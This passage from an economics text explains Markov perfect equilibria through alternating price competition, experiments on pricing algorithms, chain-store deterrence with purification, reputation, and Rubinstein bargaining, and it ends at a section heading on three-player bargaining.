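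Equilibria that depend on an invented state can also be robust in this sense. Doraszelski and Escobar apply their method to the prisoner's dilemma with the added states "on" and "off". Suppose mutual cooperation pays 1, mutual defection pays 0, and a lone defector gets 2 while the cooperator gets −1. With δ = 0.9, they find three symmetric Markov equilibria, all of them robust: permanent defection, the trigger strategy, and one in which both players cooperate with probability about 0.75 as long as the state is "on". Under Maskin and Tirole's definition, "on" and "off" are the same state, so only permanent defection remains.

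## Price competition with alternating moves

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the Markov restriction rules out cooperation because today's action has no effect on the decision the opponent faces tomorrow. If players take turns, each action is still in force when the opponent responds, so it becomes part of the state. *A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly, II* (Maskin and Tirole, 1988) uses such a model to show that firms can keep prices high in a Markov perfect equilibrium.

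Suppose Ada and Ben run firms that make the same product at no cost. Ada sets her price in odd periods and Ben sets his in even ones, and each price lasts two periods. Customers buy from the cheaper firm, or split equally if the prices match. The paper's numerical example has seven possible prices, which run from 0 to 6 when measured in sixths. A market price of p yields a total profit proportional to p(6 − p). The monopoly price is therefore 3, which yields 9, or 4.5 for each firm if both charge it.

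When Ada is about to move, her own old price is about to lapse, so the only payoff-relevant fact is Ben's current price. A Markov strategy is a list of replies, one for each price the rival might be charging. Write V(q) for what a firm can expect if it is about to move and the rival charges q, and W(p) for what it can expect if it has just charged p for a period and the rival is about to move. Then

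V(q) = max over p of { π(p, q) + δ · W(p) }

W(p) = expected value over q′ of { π(p, q′) + δ · V(q′) }

where π is the firm's profit in one period and q′ is the rival's reply to p. Two lists of replies form a Markov perfect equilibrium if each firm's reply to every q attains the maximum in the first equation.

### Two equilibria with the same seven prices

Maskin and Tirole give two very different solutions, both of which are equilibria when δ is close enough to 1. In each, the two firms use the same list of replies. The probabilities below are for δ = 0.9:

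| Rival's current price | Total profit at that price | Reply in the stable-price equilibrium | Reply in the price cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 or 3, equally likely | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 (21%) or 5 (79%) |

The stable-price equilibrium formalises the "kinked demand curve", a 1939 explanation of why prices rarely change in markets with few sellers. If Ada raises her price above 3, Ben stays at 3 and she loses all her customers. If she cuts her price, he cuts his further.

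Staying at 3 earns Ada 4.5 per period, or 45 in total. If she undercuts to 2, she earns 8 at once. Ben replies with 1, so she earns nothing in the next period. She can then go back to 3, but she again earns nothing because Ben's price of 1 is still in force. After that both charge 3 again. The deviation is worth 8 + 0.9³ · 45 = 40.8, so she is better off staying at 3.

The firms have to randomise at a price of 1 because neither always returning to 3 nor always staying at 1 would be an equilibrium. If a firm facing a price of 1 always returned to 3, Ada could cut from 3 straight to 1, earn 5 immediately and 5 again while Ben returned to 3, and then join him there. That is worth 5 + 4.5 + 0.81 · 45 = 45.95, slightly more than the 45 from staying at 3. If firms always stayed at 1, each would earn 2.5 per period, or 25 in total, and either could get 40.5 by returning to 3. With even odds, a firm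 facing a price of 1 is indifferent between the two replies, and a cut from 3 to 1 is worth only 43. Firms that start at 3 never reach a price of 1, so the randomisation serves only to make the threat credible.

Firms need to randomise because there are only a few possible prices. A price of 1 yields more than half the monopoly profit, so a firm is tempted to cut to 1 if its rival will immediately return to the monopoly price. If the steps between prices are small enough, there is a price that yields only just over a quarter of the monopoly profit. Firms can then use that price for the price war and always return to the monopoly price afterwards, without randomising.

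In the other equilibrium, named after the economist Francis Edgeworth, prices never settle. The firms undercut each other from 5 down to 0, until one of them jumps back to 5. Suppose Ben charges 3, and Ada can match him or undercut to 2. If she matches, she earns 4.5 at once, but Ben undercuts to 2 in the next period, and her total is 23.4. If she undercuts, she earns 8 at once and 26.3 in total. Each firm cuts its price because it correctly expects the other to do so.

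Here the firms randomise on the path of play. At a price of 0 both want prices to rise, but whichever firm raises its price first sells nothing while the other undercuts to 4. Together they earn 8, 9, 8 and 5 in successive periods of the price war and nothing in the periods around the jump. A cycle takes about 6.3 periods on average, so their joint profit is about 4.8 per period, slightly more than half the monopoly profit.

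### How low profits can go

Maskin and Tirole prove that these two patterns are typical when firms are patient and the steps between prices are small. Every Markov perfect equilibrium either settles at one price or never settles. A stable price below the monopoly price must yield at least about four sevenths of the monopoly profit, and a stable price above it must yield at least about two thirds.

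The bound of two thirds comes from a firm's option to undercut. A firm at a stable price above the monopoly level can cut to the monopoly price and earn the whole monopoly profit for one period. At worst, it then earns nothing for two periods before it can return to the stable price. The firm gives up half the total profit at the stable price for three periods, so that total must be at least two thirds of the monopoly profit to deter the cut. If the stable price is too low, a firm gains by raising its price well above that level, because the price then takes several periods to come back down.

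Price cycles also leave the firms with substantial profits. In a symmetric equilibrium, each firm earns on average at least about a quarter of the monopoly profit. The only Markov perfect equilibrium that comes close to the full monopoly profit is the one with a stable price at the monopoly level. It is also the only symmetric equilibrium that the firms would never both want to abandon for another Markov perfect equilibrium, even during a price war.

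### The same market with simultaneous moves

If Ada and Ben set new prices simultaneously in every period, no earlier price is payoff-relevant. Markov play then reduces to equilibria of the one-period game, where a firm facing any price above 1 would rather undercut than match. In equilibrium, both firms charge 0 or both charge 1. In general, the highest equilibrium price is one step above cost, so profits fall close to zero as the steps become small.

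A trigger strategy that punishes undercutting with a price of 0 would restore the monopoly price, since a firm with δ = 0.9 would earn 45 by staying at 3 and only 8 by undercutting. But like the trigger strategy in the prisoner's dilemma, it is not Markov.

With alternating moves, Ben has a reason to respond to Ada's price cut even if he has no interest in punishing her. Her low price will still be in place when he moves, and he will sell nothing unless he responds. Maskin and Tirole argue that this is closer to what economists traditionally meant when they wrote informally about firms reacting to one another, as in the kinked demand curve story. A firm cuts its price to win back customers and does not need to track who started the price war. Even with a known last period, equilibrium stays well away from the competitive outcome if the horizon is long enough.

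The Markov restriction still removes many equilibria when moves alternate, but not the same ones as when moves are simultaneous. Lagunoff and Matsui (1996), in *Asynchronous Choice in Repeated Coordination Games*, point out that Dutta's folk theorem covers two-player games with alternating moves whenever the feasible payoffs fill an area. The price game meets this condition, and each firm can hold the other to 0 by always charging 0. With unrestricted strategies, patient firms can therefore reach nearly any division of any total up to the monopoly profit, including totals close to zero. Markov strategies exclude the outcomes in which both firms earn very little but keep the equal split of the monopoly profit. With simultaneous moves, they exclude the monopoly profit and keep the outcomes near zero. Restricting firms to Markov strategies therefore rules out collusion only when moves are simultaneous.

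Maskin and Tirole defend the assumption of alternating moves by letting firms choose when to move. A price again lasts two periods, but a firm without a current price may sit out a period. If both firms are setting prices simultaneously and earning almost nothing, either can earn far more by sitting out once, which starts alternation. Symmetric equilibria with alternating moves therefore survive when firms choose their timing, while those with simultaneous moves do not. The argument still requires a price to bind for a while, because a firm that could withdraw its price before the rival responded would not be committed to it.

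### Coordination without loss

In one class of games with alternating moves, restricting strategies to Markov ones does not lower the players' payoffs. Suppose Ada and Ben each use standard A or standard B. Both receive the same payoff, which is 2 if both use A, 1 if both use B, and 0 if they differ.

If the players choose simultaneously in every period, both playing B forever is an equilibrium, because neither gains by switching alone. This equilibrium is also Markov, so restricting memory does not eliminate it. Lagunoff and Matsui show that alternating moves do eliminate it if the players are patient, even when strategies are unrestricted.

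The proof starts from a history after which both players use A. Let v be the lowest discounted average payoff that any subgame-perfect equilibrium gives after such a history. The player about to move can stay with A and get 2 in this period, and both players are still using A when the other moves. Therefore v is at least (1 − δ)·2 + δv, so it must be 2. No threat can make the players leave A, whatever the discount factor.

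This step requires identical payoffs. Ben moves next, and v is a lower bound on Ada's payoff only because his payoff is also hers. Any punishment that hurt her would hurt him equally, so he would carry it out only if skipping it led to an even worse punishment. The losses would have to keep growing, which is impossible with bounded payoffs.

Now suppose both use B and Ada is about to move. If she switches to A, they earn 0 for one period, then Ben also switches and they earn 2 for ever, which gives an average of 2δ. Staying with B for ever gives 1, and waiting for Ben to switch first only delays the gain. If δ is above 1/2, she therefore switches at once in every subgame-perfect equilibrium. Each starting position then has a single equilibrium payoff. Since a Markov equilibrium also exists, payoff preservation holds. If δ is below 1/2, the players can remain at B.

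The general theorem covers any finite number of players and also turns that come at random times. It has four conditions:

- All players rank outcomes identically, with payoffs that differ at most by a positive factor and a constant.
- No two players revise their actions at the same moment.
- Players discount future payoffs. With long-run averages, the losses in the argument above could be too small to matter.
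- Players are patient enough to accept a temporary loss in order to reach the best outcome.

Folk theorems apply again as soon as payoffs are no longer perfectly aligned. Suppose one outcome is best for both players, but they disagree slightly about the others, so that the feasible payoffs fill an area. By Dutta's theorem, very patient players can then sustain nearly any payoffs above their long-run minmax, including poor ones. Very impatient players can get stuck at any outcome where each player would strictly lose by deviating unilaterally.

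In some games, the best outcome is the only equilibrium outcome for a range of discount factors between these extremes. If each player's payoffs run from 0 to 10 and neither gets more than 3 outside the best outcome, Lagunoff and Matsui's condition guarantees this for δ between 0.3 and about 0.51. As players become more patient, bad equilibria can therefore disappear and then return.

### Programs that learn to set prices

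The alternating price game has become a test case for whether pricing software could learn to collude without being told to. Klein (2021), in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, used Q-learning, a simple trial-and-error learning method. For each price the rival might charge, the program keeps an estimate of the long-run profit from each possible reply. After trying a reply, it moves the estimate towards the profit from the two periods that followed plus the discounted value of its best reply to the rival's new price. These are the same terms as in the value equations above, but the program learns them from experience.

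Klein let two such programs play 1,000 runs of 500,000 periods each, with the same seven prices and δ = 0.95. The programs chose at random at first and gradually stopped experimenting. In 667 runs they ended in a Nash equilibrium with profits above those of a highly competitive price cycle, and in 241 of these both charged the monopoly price. Klein then forced one program to undercut the other in the monopoly-price runs. The other responded with its own cuts, prices returned to the monopoly level within a few periods, and the undercutting program lost money overall.

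These outcomes resemble Maskin and Tirole's equilibria but do not reproduce them. Q-learning cannot learn to randomise, so the programs could not learn the mixed replies that the equilibria on this grid require. With 25 prices instead of seven, they hardly ever reached a Nash equilibrium. Most runs ended in price cycles in which the same program always made the costly jump to a higher price and the other took advantage of it.

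Klein's programs based their prices only on the rival's current price. When he also let them use their own previous price, profits rose moderately, but the programs learned more slowly and reached equilibrium less often. In an earlier experiment by Calvano and colleagues with simultaneous moves, programs needed a memory of past prices to collude. This difference matches the theory, since the rival's last price is payoff-relevant only when moves alternate.

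Siegieda (2026), in *Convergence to multiple price equilibria in algorithmic collusion*, repeated Klein's basic experiment and varied what one of the programs could see. The runs ended as follows, in percent:

| Information | Price 1 | Price 2 | Price 3 (monopoly) | Price 4 | Cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both see the rival's price | 0 | 42.0 | 25.2 | 3.3 | 29.5 |
| One program sees no prices | 74.2 | 16.4 | 8.4 | 1.0 | 0 |
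| One also sees its own last price | 0 | 40.6 | 51.2 | 3.2 | 5.0 |

Programs given no price information cannot respond to a price cut, and most of their runs ended at a price of 1, the highest that Markov play allows with simultaneous moves. A program's own last price is not payoff-relevant, but when one program stored its own, the share of runs at the monopoly price doubled. So memory can affect whether programs reach a high price even when it isn't needed to sustain that price. Siegieda tested only one set of prices and learning parameters, so the size of this effect may differ in other markets.

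Real firms do not take turns on a fixed schedule. In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026) let programs set prices for firms selling similar but not identical products. The programs changed prices at random times, and the study varied how often both did so at once. When the programs received the rival's current price, they kept profits high even if they never moved together. When they received only the rival's average price since their own last move, they colluded much less unless they usually moved together.

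Programs that saw no prices also reached high profits when they moved simultaneously, where Markov equilibrium would predict competition. Conjeaud and colleagues attribute this to how the programs learn. After a spell of low prices, both lower their estimates of what low prices earn, switch to high prices at about the same time, and find that high prices are profitable. When the programs moved at separate times, one would raise its price while the other's was still low, and the high profits disappeared. These high prices did not depend on any threat, so the theory of Markov equilibrium is little help in predicting when they will occur.

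These experiments may not reveal much about existing markets. The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) found little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices. It also describes an experiment in which collusion broke down once programs left the environment they had trained in. *Artificial Collusion*, a critique by den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, argues that Q-learning finds collusive equilibria only on timescales irrelevant to a firm's objective. In Klein's runs, each program set its price 250,000 times, which would take more than 28 years for a firm that changed its price every hour.

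## The chain store facing entrants with short memories

When patient firms take turns setting prices, the game has many equilibria that depend on the past, and the Markov restriction rules out most of them by assumption. Bhaskar and colleagues identified a class of games in which the players' own incentives rule out such equilibria. In these games, players move one at a time, forget the distant past and are slightly unsure of one another's payoffs. The main example is the chain store.

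Suppose Ada owns the store. In each period a new entrant decides whether to open a rival shop. If he does, Ada either fights him with a price war or accommodates him. Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2012), in *A Foundation for Markov Equilibria with Finite Social Memory*, an earlier version of the paper, used these payoffs, where c > 0 is what a price war costs Ada:

| Outcome | Entrant | Ada |
|---|---|---|
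| Entrant stays out | 1 | 1 |
| Entrant enters, Ada accommodates | 2 | 0 |
| Entrant enters, Ada fights | 0 | −c |

Each entrant cares only about his own period and sees only what happened in the period before (no entry, a fight or an accommodation). Ada remembers everything and discounts her payoffs by δ. The examples below use c = 1 and δ = 0.9.

If the game lasted one period, Ada would accommodate, since 0 is better than −1, so the entrant would enter. Past outcomes don't affect anyone's payoffs, so in the Markov equilibrium the same thing happens in every period and Ada earns nothing. If nobody ever entered, she would earn 1 per period, or 10 in total.

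### Why a simple threat fails

If entrants remembered everything, they would stay out under a trigger strategy in which a single accommodation leads all later entrants to enter. Fighting lowers Ada's payoff by c once and preserves a payoff of 1 in every later period, which is worthwhile if δ is above c/(1 + c), or 1/2 in the example.

With one period of memory, the closest equivalent is for entrants to enter only if Ada accommodated in the previous period. An entrant who has just seen an accommodation will enter only if he expects another. But Ada would do better to fight him, because the next entrant would see only the fight and stay out, as would everyone after him. Fighting is therefore worth −1 + 0.9·10 = 8 to her. An entrant who sees an accommodation should therefore expect a fight and stay out. Accommodating then has no bad consequences for Ada, so she has no reason to fight an entrant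 who has not just seen an accommodation. Bhaskar and colleagues cite a 1997 proof by Ahn that, for almost all discount factors, no equilibrium without randomization deters entry.

### Deterrence by randomization

Suppose instead that Ada fights each entrant with probability 1/2, whatever has happened before. An entrant then gets 1 on average from entering, the same as from staying out, so he is willing to enter with any probability, including one that depends on what he saw. Let that probability be p after a fight or a period without entry, and a higher number q after an accommodation.

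Ada must be indifferent too. Write X for what she expects at the start of a period in which the chance of entry is p, and Y for what she expects when it is q. Once someone has entered, fighting is worth −c + δX and accommodating is worth δY, so she is indifferent if δ(X − Y) = c. The only difference between X and Y is the chance of entry. If the entrant stays out, she gets 1 + δX. If he enters, she gets −c + δX, since she may as well fight. An entry therefore costs her 1 + c, which means that X − Y = (q − p)(1 + c). Combining the two equations gives

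q − p = c / [δ(1 + c)]

In the example, the gap is 5/9. If p = 0, nobody ever enters and Ada earns 10. If somebody did enter, fighting would be worth 8, as before. If she accommodated, she would earn nothing in that period and the next entrant would enter with probability 5/9, so her expected payoff would also be 0.9·[(4/9)·10 + (5/9)·8] = 8.

Any p from 0 to 4/9 gives an equilibrium of this kind. Ada's payoff falls from 10 to 10/9 as p rises, but it is always higher than her payoff in the Markov equilibrium.

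In these equilibria, every player replies optimally after every history, but the entrants don't strictly prefer the actions they take. With p = 0, an entrant who saw an accommodation enters more than half the time and one who saw no entry never enters, although both face the same chance of a fight. Game theorists call such equilibria belief-free because each player's action is optimal whatever she believes about what the others have seen.

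### Harsanyi's account of mixed equilibria

Players are indifferent in every mixed equilibrium, so it is unclear why they would randomize in exactly the right proportions. In 1973 John Harsanyi offered an answer by giving each player a small private reason to prefer one action. Pei (2023), in *Lecture 14*, illustrates the idea with a standard coordination game, which we retell here as a choice between a film and a play. Ada and Ben each choose one, and both get 0 if they choose differently. If both choose the film, Ada gets 2 and Ben gets 1. If both choose the play, Ada gets 1 and Ben gets 2. In the mixed equilibrium, Ada chooses the film with probability 2/3 and Ben with probability 1/3.

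Now suppose that going to the film gives each of them a small extra payoff, drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.1 and known only to them. In equilibrium, Ada goes to the film if her extra payoff is above about 0.036, and Ben goes if his is above about 0.068. Neither randomizes, and each strictly prefers their choice except at the exact cutoff. But because they can't see each other's extra payoffs, Ben thinks Ada will choose the film with probability 64%, and she thinks he will with probability 32%. If the extra payoffs are at most 0.01, these probabilities become 66.4% and 33.2%, and they approach the original 2/3 and 1/3 as the extra payoffs shrink.

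An equilibrium is purifiable if equilibria of games with private payoff shocks approach it as the shocks shrink to zero. Harsanyi proved that in almost all finite games played once, every equilibrium is purifiable.

### How deterrence unravels

Bhaskar and colleagues applied the same test to the chain store. In every period the entrant gets a private bonus for staying out, and Ada gets one for fighting. Each bonus lies between 0 and some small number ε and is independent of all the others. The player learns it just before moving.

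Suppose somebody enters at date 10. The entrant at date 11 will see how Ada responds, but neither he nor any later entrant will see what happened at date 9. Events before date 10 therefore don't affect what she will earn from fighting or accommodating. Without the bonus, she might be indifferent between the two and could let her choice depend on date 9. The bonus makes the probability of an exact tie zero, so she fights if the bonus is large enough, and the cutoff is the same whatever happened at date 9.

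The entrant at date 10 saw what happened at date 9. But the chance of a fight does not depend on it, and his own bonus breaks any tie, so his decision does not depend on it either.

The same reasoning applies to the entrant at date 11, who therefore ignores what Ada does at date 10. Fighting now earns her only the bonus. If ε is below 1, the bonus does not cover the cost of the price war, and she always accommodates. Every entrant then enters, because 2 is more than 1 + ε. Ada's payoff drops from as much as 10 to 0, however small the shocks are.

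Shocks could easily produce a 5/9 chance of entry, as they produced the right odds for the film. But if the entrant's prospects are the same after two outcomes, shocks cannot produce a 5/9 chance of entry after one and no chance after the other.

The mixed equilibria exist in the exact game, and the objection to them is that they are fragile. Bhaskar and colleagues consider purifiability an uncontroversial requirement, since every model leaves out some private information about payoffs. They also need the stronger assumption that the shocks are independent over time. If Ada's cost of fighting were private and stayed the same over time, entrants could learn something about her future behavior from her past fights, so they would have good reason to look at the record.

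### The general theorem

The theorem covers games with any number of players in which only one player moves at a time. All players except possibly one live for at most a fixed number of periods and see only what happens during their lives. Each public signal depends only on the current state and action, and the shocks depend on history only through the state. Under these conditions, every purifiable equilibrium is Markov.

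The proof extends the chain store argument. Suppose a past event does not affect the current state. Since the short-lived players eventually die, there is a last date at which one of them could still respond to the event. Whoever moves at that date faces the same decision whether or not the event happened, because nobody will respond to it later. A shock breaks any tie, so that player ignores the event. The same reasoning then applies to the player who moves one period earlier, and so on back to the date of the event. The player with unlimited memory, if there is one, also ignores the event because nobody else would respond to it.

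The definition of purifiability here is deliberately weak. An equilibrium qualifies if it survives under just one sequence of shrinking shocks, and the analyst may choose the shocks to suit the equilibrium. Non-Markov equilibria are still not purifiable under this definition.

Bhaskar made this argument in 1998 for a model of pensions, which Pei also describes. In each period a young person decides how much to give to the previous generation, and later receives whatever the next generation gives. With full records, a trigger strategy supports generous transfers. If some people's actions keep dropping out of the record, for almost all payoffs nobody gives anything in any equilibrium without randomization. Equilibria with randomization can restore the transfers by making each generation indifferent about whether to punish the one before, but small private shocks eliminate the transfers again.

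Bounded memory can describe firms, even though they can outlive their owners. A firm is run by a succession of managers, and Bhaskar and colleagues point out that each may care about all future profits, because the price of the firm reflects them, without having seen the distant past. The alternating price game from the previous section fits this description, but random production costs would not work as the shocks there. A firm that charges more than its rival sells nothing, so its costs do not affect its profit and cannot break ties. Cost shocks do work if firms choose quantities, or if their products differ enough that each always sells something.

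The stricter requirement that every action be the unique best reply would also lead to Markov strategies, because the backward argument would then work without shocks. A small cost of complexity has a similar effect. But uniqueness rules out all randomization, including the kind that supports the stable monopoly price in Maskin and Tirole's example. Purification allows players to randomize as long as the odds depend only on the state.

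Managers could also tell their successors what happened, but Bhaskar and colleagues did not analyse a model with communication. They say there would always be an equilibrium in which nobody passes on any information. They also conjecture that owners selling their firms would not report the past truthfully, since each would describe whichever history made the firm most valuable.

### Simultaneous moves

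The result fails if Ada and the entrant move at the same time. Bhaskar and colleagues changed the payoffs slightly for this case, with the entrant's payoff first and z > 0:

| | Ada accommodates | Ada fights |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant enters | 2, 0 | 0, −c |
| Entrant stays out | 1, 1 + z | 1, 1 |

"Fighting" now means preparing for a price war before Ada knows whether anyone will enter. Accommodating is better for her in the current period whatever the entrant does, so in the only Markov equilibrium, the entrant enters and Ada accommodates in every period.

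Now suppose the entrant stays out and Ada fights at date 1 and after any period in which they did the same. After any other outcome, the entrant enters and Ada accommodates. These strategies require only one period of memory. If Ada stops fighting, she gains z once and loses 1 in every later period, so she keeps fighting if z is below δ/(1 − δ), which is 9 in the example. Once deterrence has broken down, fighting lowers her payoff by c and does not restore deterrence. The entrant also strictly prefers his action in both cases, because he correctly predicts what Ada will do. Small enough shocks change nobody's choice, so the equilibrium is purifiable even though it is not Markov.

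When players move simultaneously, each looks at the previous period because the other does. This reason disappears when they move sequentially. Ada would see that somebody had entered, and under the same rule the next entrant would come in whether she fought or not, so she would accommodate. Entrants who foresaw this would enter.

Mailath and Olszewski (2011) proved a folk theorem for repeated games with simultaneous moves, using equilibria in which players need only finite memory and always have strict incentives. Purification therefore does little to justify the Markov restriction in such games, though it may still do so under special conditions. For example, Pęski found that if players receive sufficiently varied private signals and divide past histories into finitely many classes, only sequences of one-period equilibria survive.

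Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that the case for Markov strategies is stronger for decisions such as investment, entry and exit, which firms often make one at a time and in public, than for everyday competition in prices or quantities, where firms often act without knowing their rivals' latest moves.

### Signals that mix several past actions

The theorem also fails if a signal carries old information forward. In another of the paper's examples, a different person in each period chooses whether to help the previous one. Helping lowers a person's payoff by 1, and being helped raises it by 2. Each person sees only how many of the last two people helped.

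Suppose that everyone helps only after seeing 2. Along the path of play, everyone helps and earns 2 − 1 = 1. Someone who refuses after seeing 2 gives up nothing, but the next person sees 1 and also refuses, so the refuser earns 0. After seeing 0, helping is pointless because the next person will see 1 and refuse.

The delicate case is a person who sees 1, because they cannot tell which of the two people refused. If the more recent one refused, the next person will see at most 1 and will not help, whatever this person does. If the earlier one refused, helping now would bring the count back to 2 and earn help in return. The person therefore refuses if they think the more recent one is at least as likely to have refused as the earlier one. That belief is reasonable because a single departure from full cooperation leads to the first case, while the second requires at least two.

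With such beliefs, everyone has, or can have, a strict incentive, and the equilibrium survives small shocks. The backward argument fails because the next person's signal includes the previous person's action, so an old action still affects how later people will respond to a new one. Cooperation is possible in this example because people have less information. If each person saw the last two actions separately, the theorem would apply and nobody would help.

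### Unlimited memory

In the last counterexample, the entrants in the original chain store game have perfect memory. Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2012) showed in *A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Infinite Horizon Perfect Information Games* that the mixed equilibrium with p = 0 is then purifiable. An entrant will react to an accommodation despite his bonus only if the chance of a fight is slightly different after it. Ada will fight with a different probability only if the next entrant's reaction also depends slightly on the earlier accommodation, and so on without end.

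Their construction makes behaviour depend on how many accommodations in a row Ada has just made. With bonuses spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, the probabilities are:

| Accommodations in a row | Chance of entry | Chance that Ada accommodates an entrant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50.00% |
| 1 | 54.52% | 52.73% |
| 2 | 54.36% | 52.72% |

After that, the differences are too small to show in the table, but they never disappear. As the bonuses shrink, every chance of entry except the first approaches 5/9, and Ada's chance of accommodating approaches 1/2, as in the original equilibrium.

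More generally, if one player in a game with shocks uses events from more than K periods ago, some other player must use events from more than K + 1 periods ago. An equilibrium is therefore either Markov or involves at least two players with unlimited memory, which is why the theorem can allow one such player but not two. The result also covers players who could remember everything but choose limited-memory strategies. However, a public label that permanently records any accommodation would substitute for unlimited memory, so purification does not rule out every equilibrium that relies on an enlarged state.

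### Which Markov equilibria are purifiable

Markov equilibria usually pass the test, and the theorem would be of little use if they didn't. Doraszelski and Escobar proved that for almost all payoffs in a finite stochastic game, every stationary Markov equilibrium is the limit of equilibria with private shocks, for any sequence of shocks that shrinks to zero. The result covers games with simultaneous moves, and its proof relies on the same smooth system of equations that makes these equilibria robust to small changes in payoffs.

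One of their examples is a market with room for only one firm. Suppose two firms earn nothing while both remain, a lone firm earns 1 per period, and a firm that leaves collects a scrap value of 5. With δ = 0.9, in one equilibrium each firm leaves with probability 1/9 in every period while both are present. If a firm stays, its rival leaves with probability 1/9, and the firm then has the market to itself from the next period, which is worth 0.9·10 = 9. Otherwise, it faces the same choice one period later, worth 0.9·5 = 4.5. Staying is therefore worth (1/9)·9 + (8/9)·4.5 = 5 on average, the same as leaving. This equilibrium is purifiable, with each firm leaving when its private reasons to do so are unusually strong. Unlike the chain store's entrants, the firms leave with the same probability whatever happened before.

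Bhaskar and colleagues extended the result to games with short-lived players. Stationary Markov strategies require no memory, so equilibria in these strategies stay the same when a series of managers with the same preferences replaces a firm's permanent owner.

The qualification "almost all" is needed because some equilibria do not survive every kind of shock. Suppose a player has two actions with identical consequences. Always choosing the first is an equilibrium, and so is always choosing the second, but small shocks make her choose sometimes one and sometimes the other, in proportions that depend on the shocks. There are no such exceptions under the weaker definition, which lets the analyst choose the shocks. The 2012 paper on perfect information proves that every stationary Markov equilibrium is purifiable in this weaker sense if one player moves at a time and there are finitely many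 players and states.

### Records in large communities

Later work extends the argument to communities in which people keep meeting new partners and know them only by their records. Bhaskar and Thomas (2019), in *Community Enforcement of Trust with Bounded Memory*, studied borrowers whose defaults stay on file for a limited time. Lenders should punish a defaulter by excluding him temporarily. But a defaulter whose record is about to be cleared has a reason to behave well, so lenders can profit by lending to him before his exclusion ends. If lenders can see exactly how old a default is, the same reasoning extends step by step to more recent defaults until no punishment is left, and no purifiable equilibrium sustains trust. As in the example of mixed signals, players do better with less precise information. A coarser record, which groups recent defaulters with those near the end of their exclusion,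 can preserve the punishment because lenders can't pick out the safe ones.

In *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei 2024), players can influence what their own records show. Purifiable cooperation can then occur in the prisoner's dilemma if defecting is more tempting against a partner who cooperates than against one who defects, as in the version Ada and Ben played earlier. If defecting is more tempting against a defector, Pei finds no purifiable equilibrium with cooperation when players can only erase signals.

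Other extensions drop the assumption that everyone knows what kind of opponent they face, so past behaviour can matter as evidence about the opponent. In the dissertation *Essays on reputation and repeated games*, Benjamin Sperisen replaces the Markov condition with a weaker one, "quasi-Markov perfection", which every purifiable equilibrium of these games must satisfy when memory is bounded. Sperisen applies this to a firm whose customers remember only its last action, and calculates the firm's highest and lowest purifiable equilibrium payoffs for almost all discount factors. *Bounded memory and incomplete information* (Sperisen, 2018) studies a related market in which the firm may be an "honest" type and customers observe its behaviour imperfectly.

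Liu and Skrzypacz analyse a similar setting, described in Pei's lecture, in which a reputation can rise and fall. Customers see a firm's last K actions and think it may be committed to good service. In every stationary equilibrium, an ordinary firm with a spotless record always cheats. It then provides good service with a probability that rises with the time since it last cheated, and customers trust it more as its record improves. Two of the conditions behind the chain store result are absent here, because customers and the firm move simultaneously and a spotless record makes it more likely that the firm is committed.

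## Bargaining between two players and among many

In the chain store game, private payoff shocks were needed to eliminate the equilibria that depend on history. When two players bargain over how to divide something, there are usually no such equilibria, even without shocks. With three or more players, such equilibria exist and can support any division.

### Two players

Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, studied two players who take turns making offers. Suppose Ada and Ben must divide a pie of size 1. Ada proposes a division at odd dates and Ben at even ones. If the other player accepts, the game ends. If not, that player makes a proposal one period later. Both discount payoffs by a factor of δ per period.

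In one equilibrium, the proposer always asks for 1/(1 + δ) and the responder accepts any offer of at least δ/(1 + δ). With δ = 0.9, these shares are about 0.526 and 0.474. A responder who refuses becomes the proposer one period later and then gets 1/(1 + δ), which is worth δ/(1 + δ) today, so refusing gains nothing. A proposer who asks for more is refused and becomes the responder one period later, which is worse. These strategies are stationary because they depend only on the state, which consists of whose turn it is and, for the responder, the offer on the table.

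Rubinstein proved that this is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium. Shaked and Sutton later found a shorter proof, and *Economic Policy under Representative Democracy* (Acemoglu 2022) gives a compact version of it. Let M and m be the tightest upper and lower bounds, across all subgame-perfect equilibria, on what a responder can expect from refusing an offer, valued at the date of the refusal. The same bounds apply to Ada and Ben because the game after a refusal looks the same whoever refused.

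A responder accepts any offer above M, so a proposer can secure 1 − M, or as close to it as she likes. Since a responder who refuses is the next proposer,

m ≥ δ(1 − M)

A responder never settles for less than m, and delay only shrinks the pie, so a proposer can never get more than 1 − m. Therefore

M ≤ δ(1 − m)

Subtracting the first inequality from the second gives M − m ≤ δ(M − m). Because δ < 1, M and m must be equal, and solving M = δ(1 − M) gives M = δ/(1 + δ).

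The subtraction also explains why threats based on the past fail here. Ben would accept less than his usual share only if rejecting it led to a continuation in which he does worse than usual. Supporting that continuation would require another with a larger departure from the usual shares, and so on, with the departure growing by a factor of at least 1/δ each time. Shares lie between 0 and 1, so the departures cannot keep growing. The players' actions are unique as well as their payoffs, since every proposer makes the same offer and every responder accepts it at once. Claim (c), payoff preservation, therefore holds, and so does claim (d) about the distribution of play.

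Uniqueness depends on how finely the players can divide the pie and how much they lose by waiting, as Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) explain in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*. Suppose Ada and Ben can divide a dollar only into whole cents, and δ is above 0.99. Any division can then be an equilibrium outcome, but the players do not need memory to support it. For example, both could always propose 80 cents for Ada and 20 for Ben. If Ada asks for 81, Ben refuses, because waiting a period for his 20 cents costs him less than one cent. Binmore and colleagues doubt that this matters much in practice, since they think people usually distinguish amounts of money more finely than degrees of patience.

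If delay costs each player a fixed amount c per period instead of a fraction of the share, the two bounds give only M − m ≤ M − m, which rules nothing out. Stationary equilibria all end in immediate agreement and can produce any division that gives the first proposer at least c. But if c is at most 1/3, other equilibria involve delay, and these must depend on history. If the players' behaviour after a refusal did not depend on the refused offer, a proposer could offer the other player what waiting was worth to him and keep the saved costs for herself. Delay wastes part of the pie, so these equilibria give payoffs that stationary equilibria cannot.

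### Three players who must all agree

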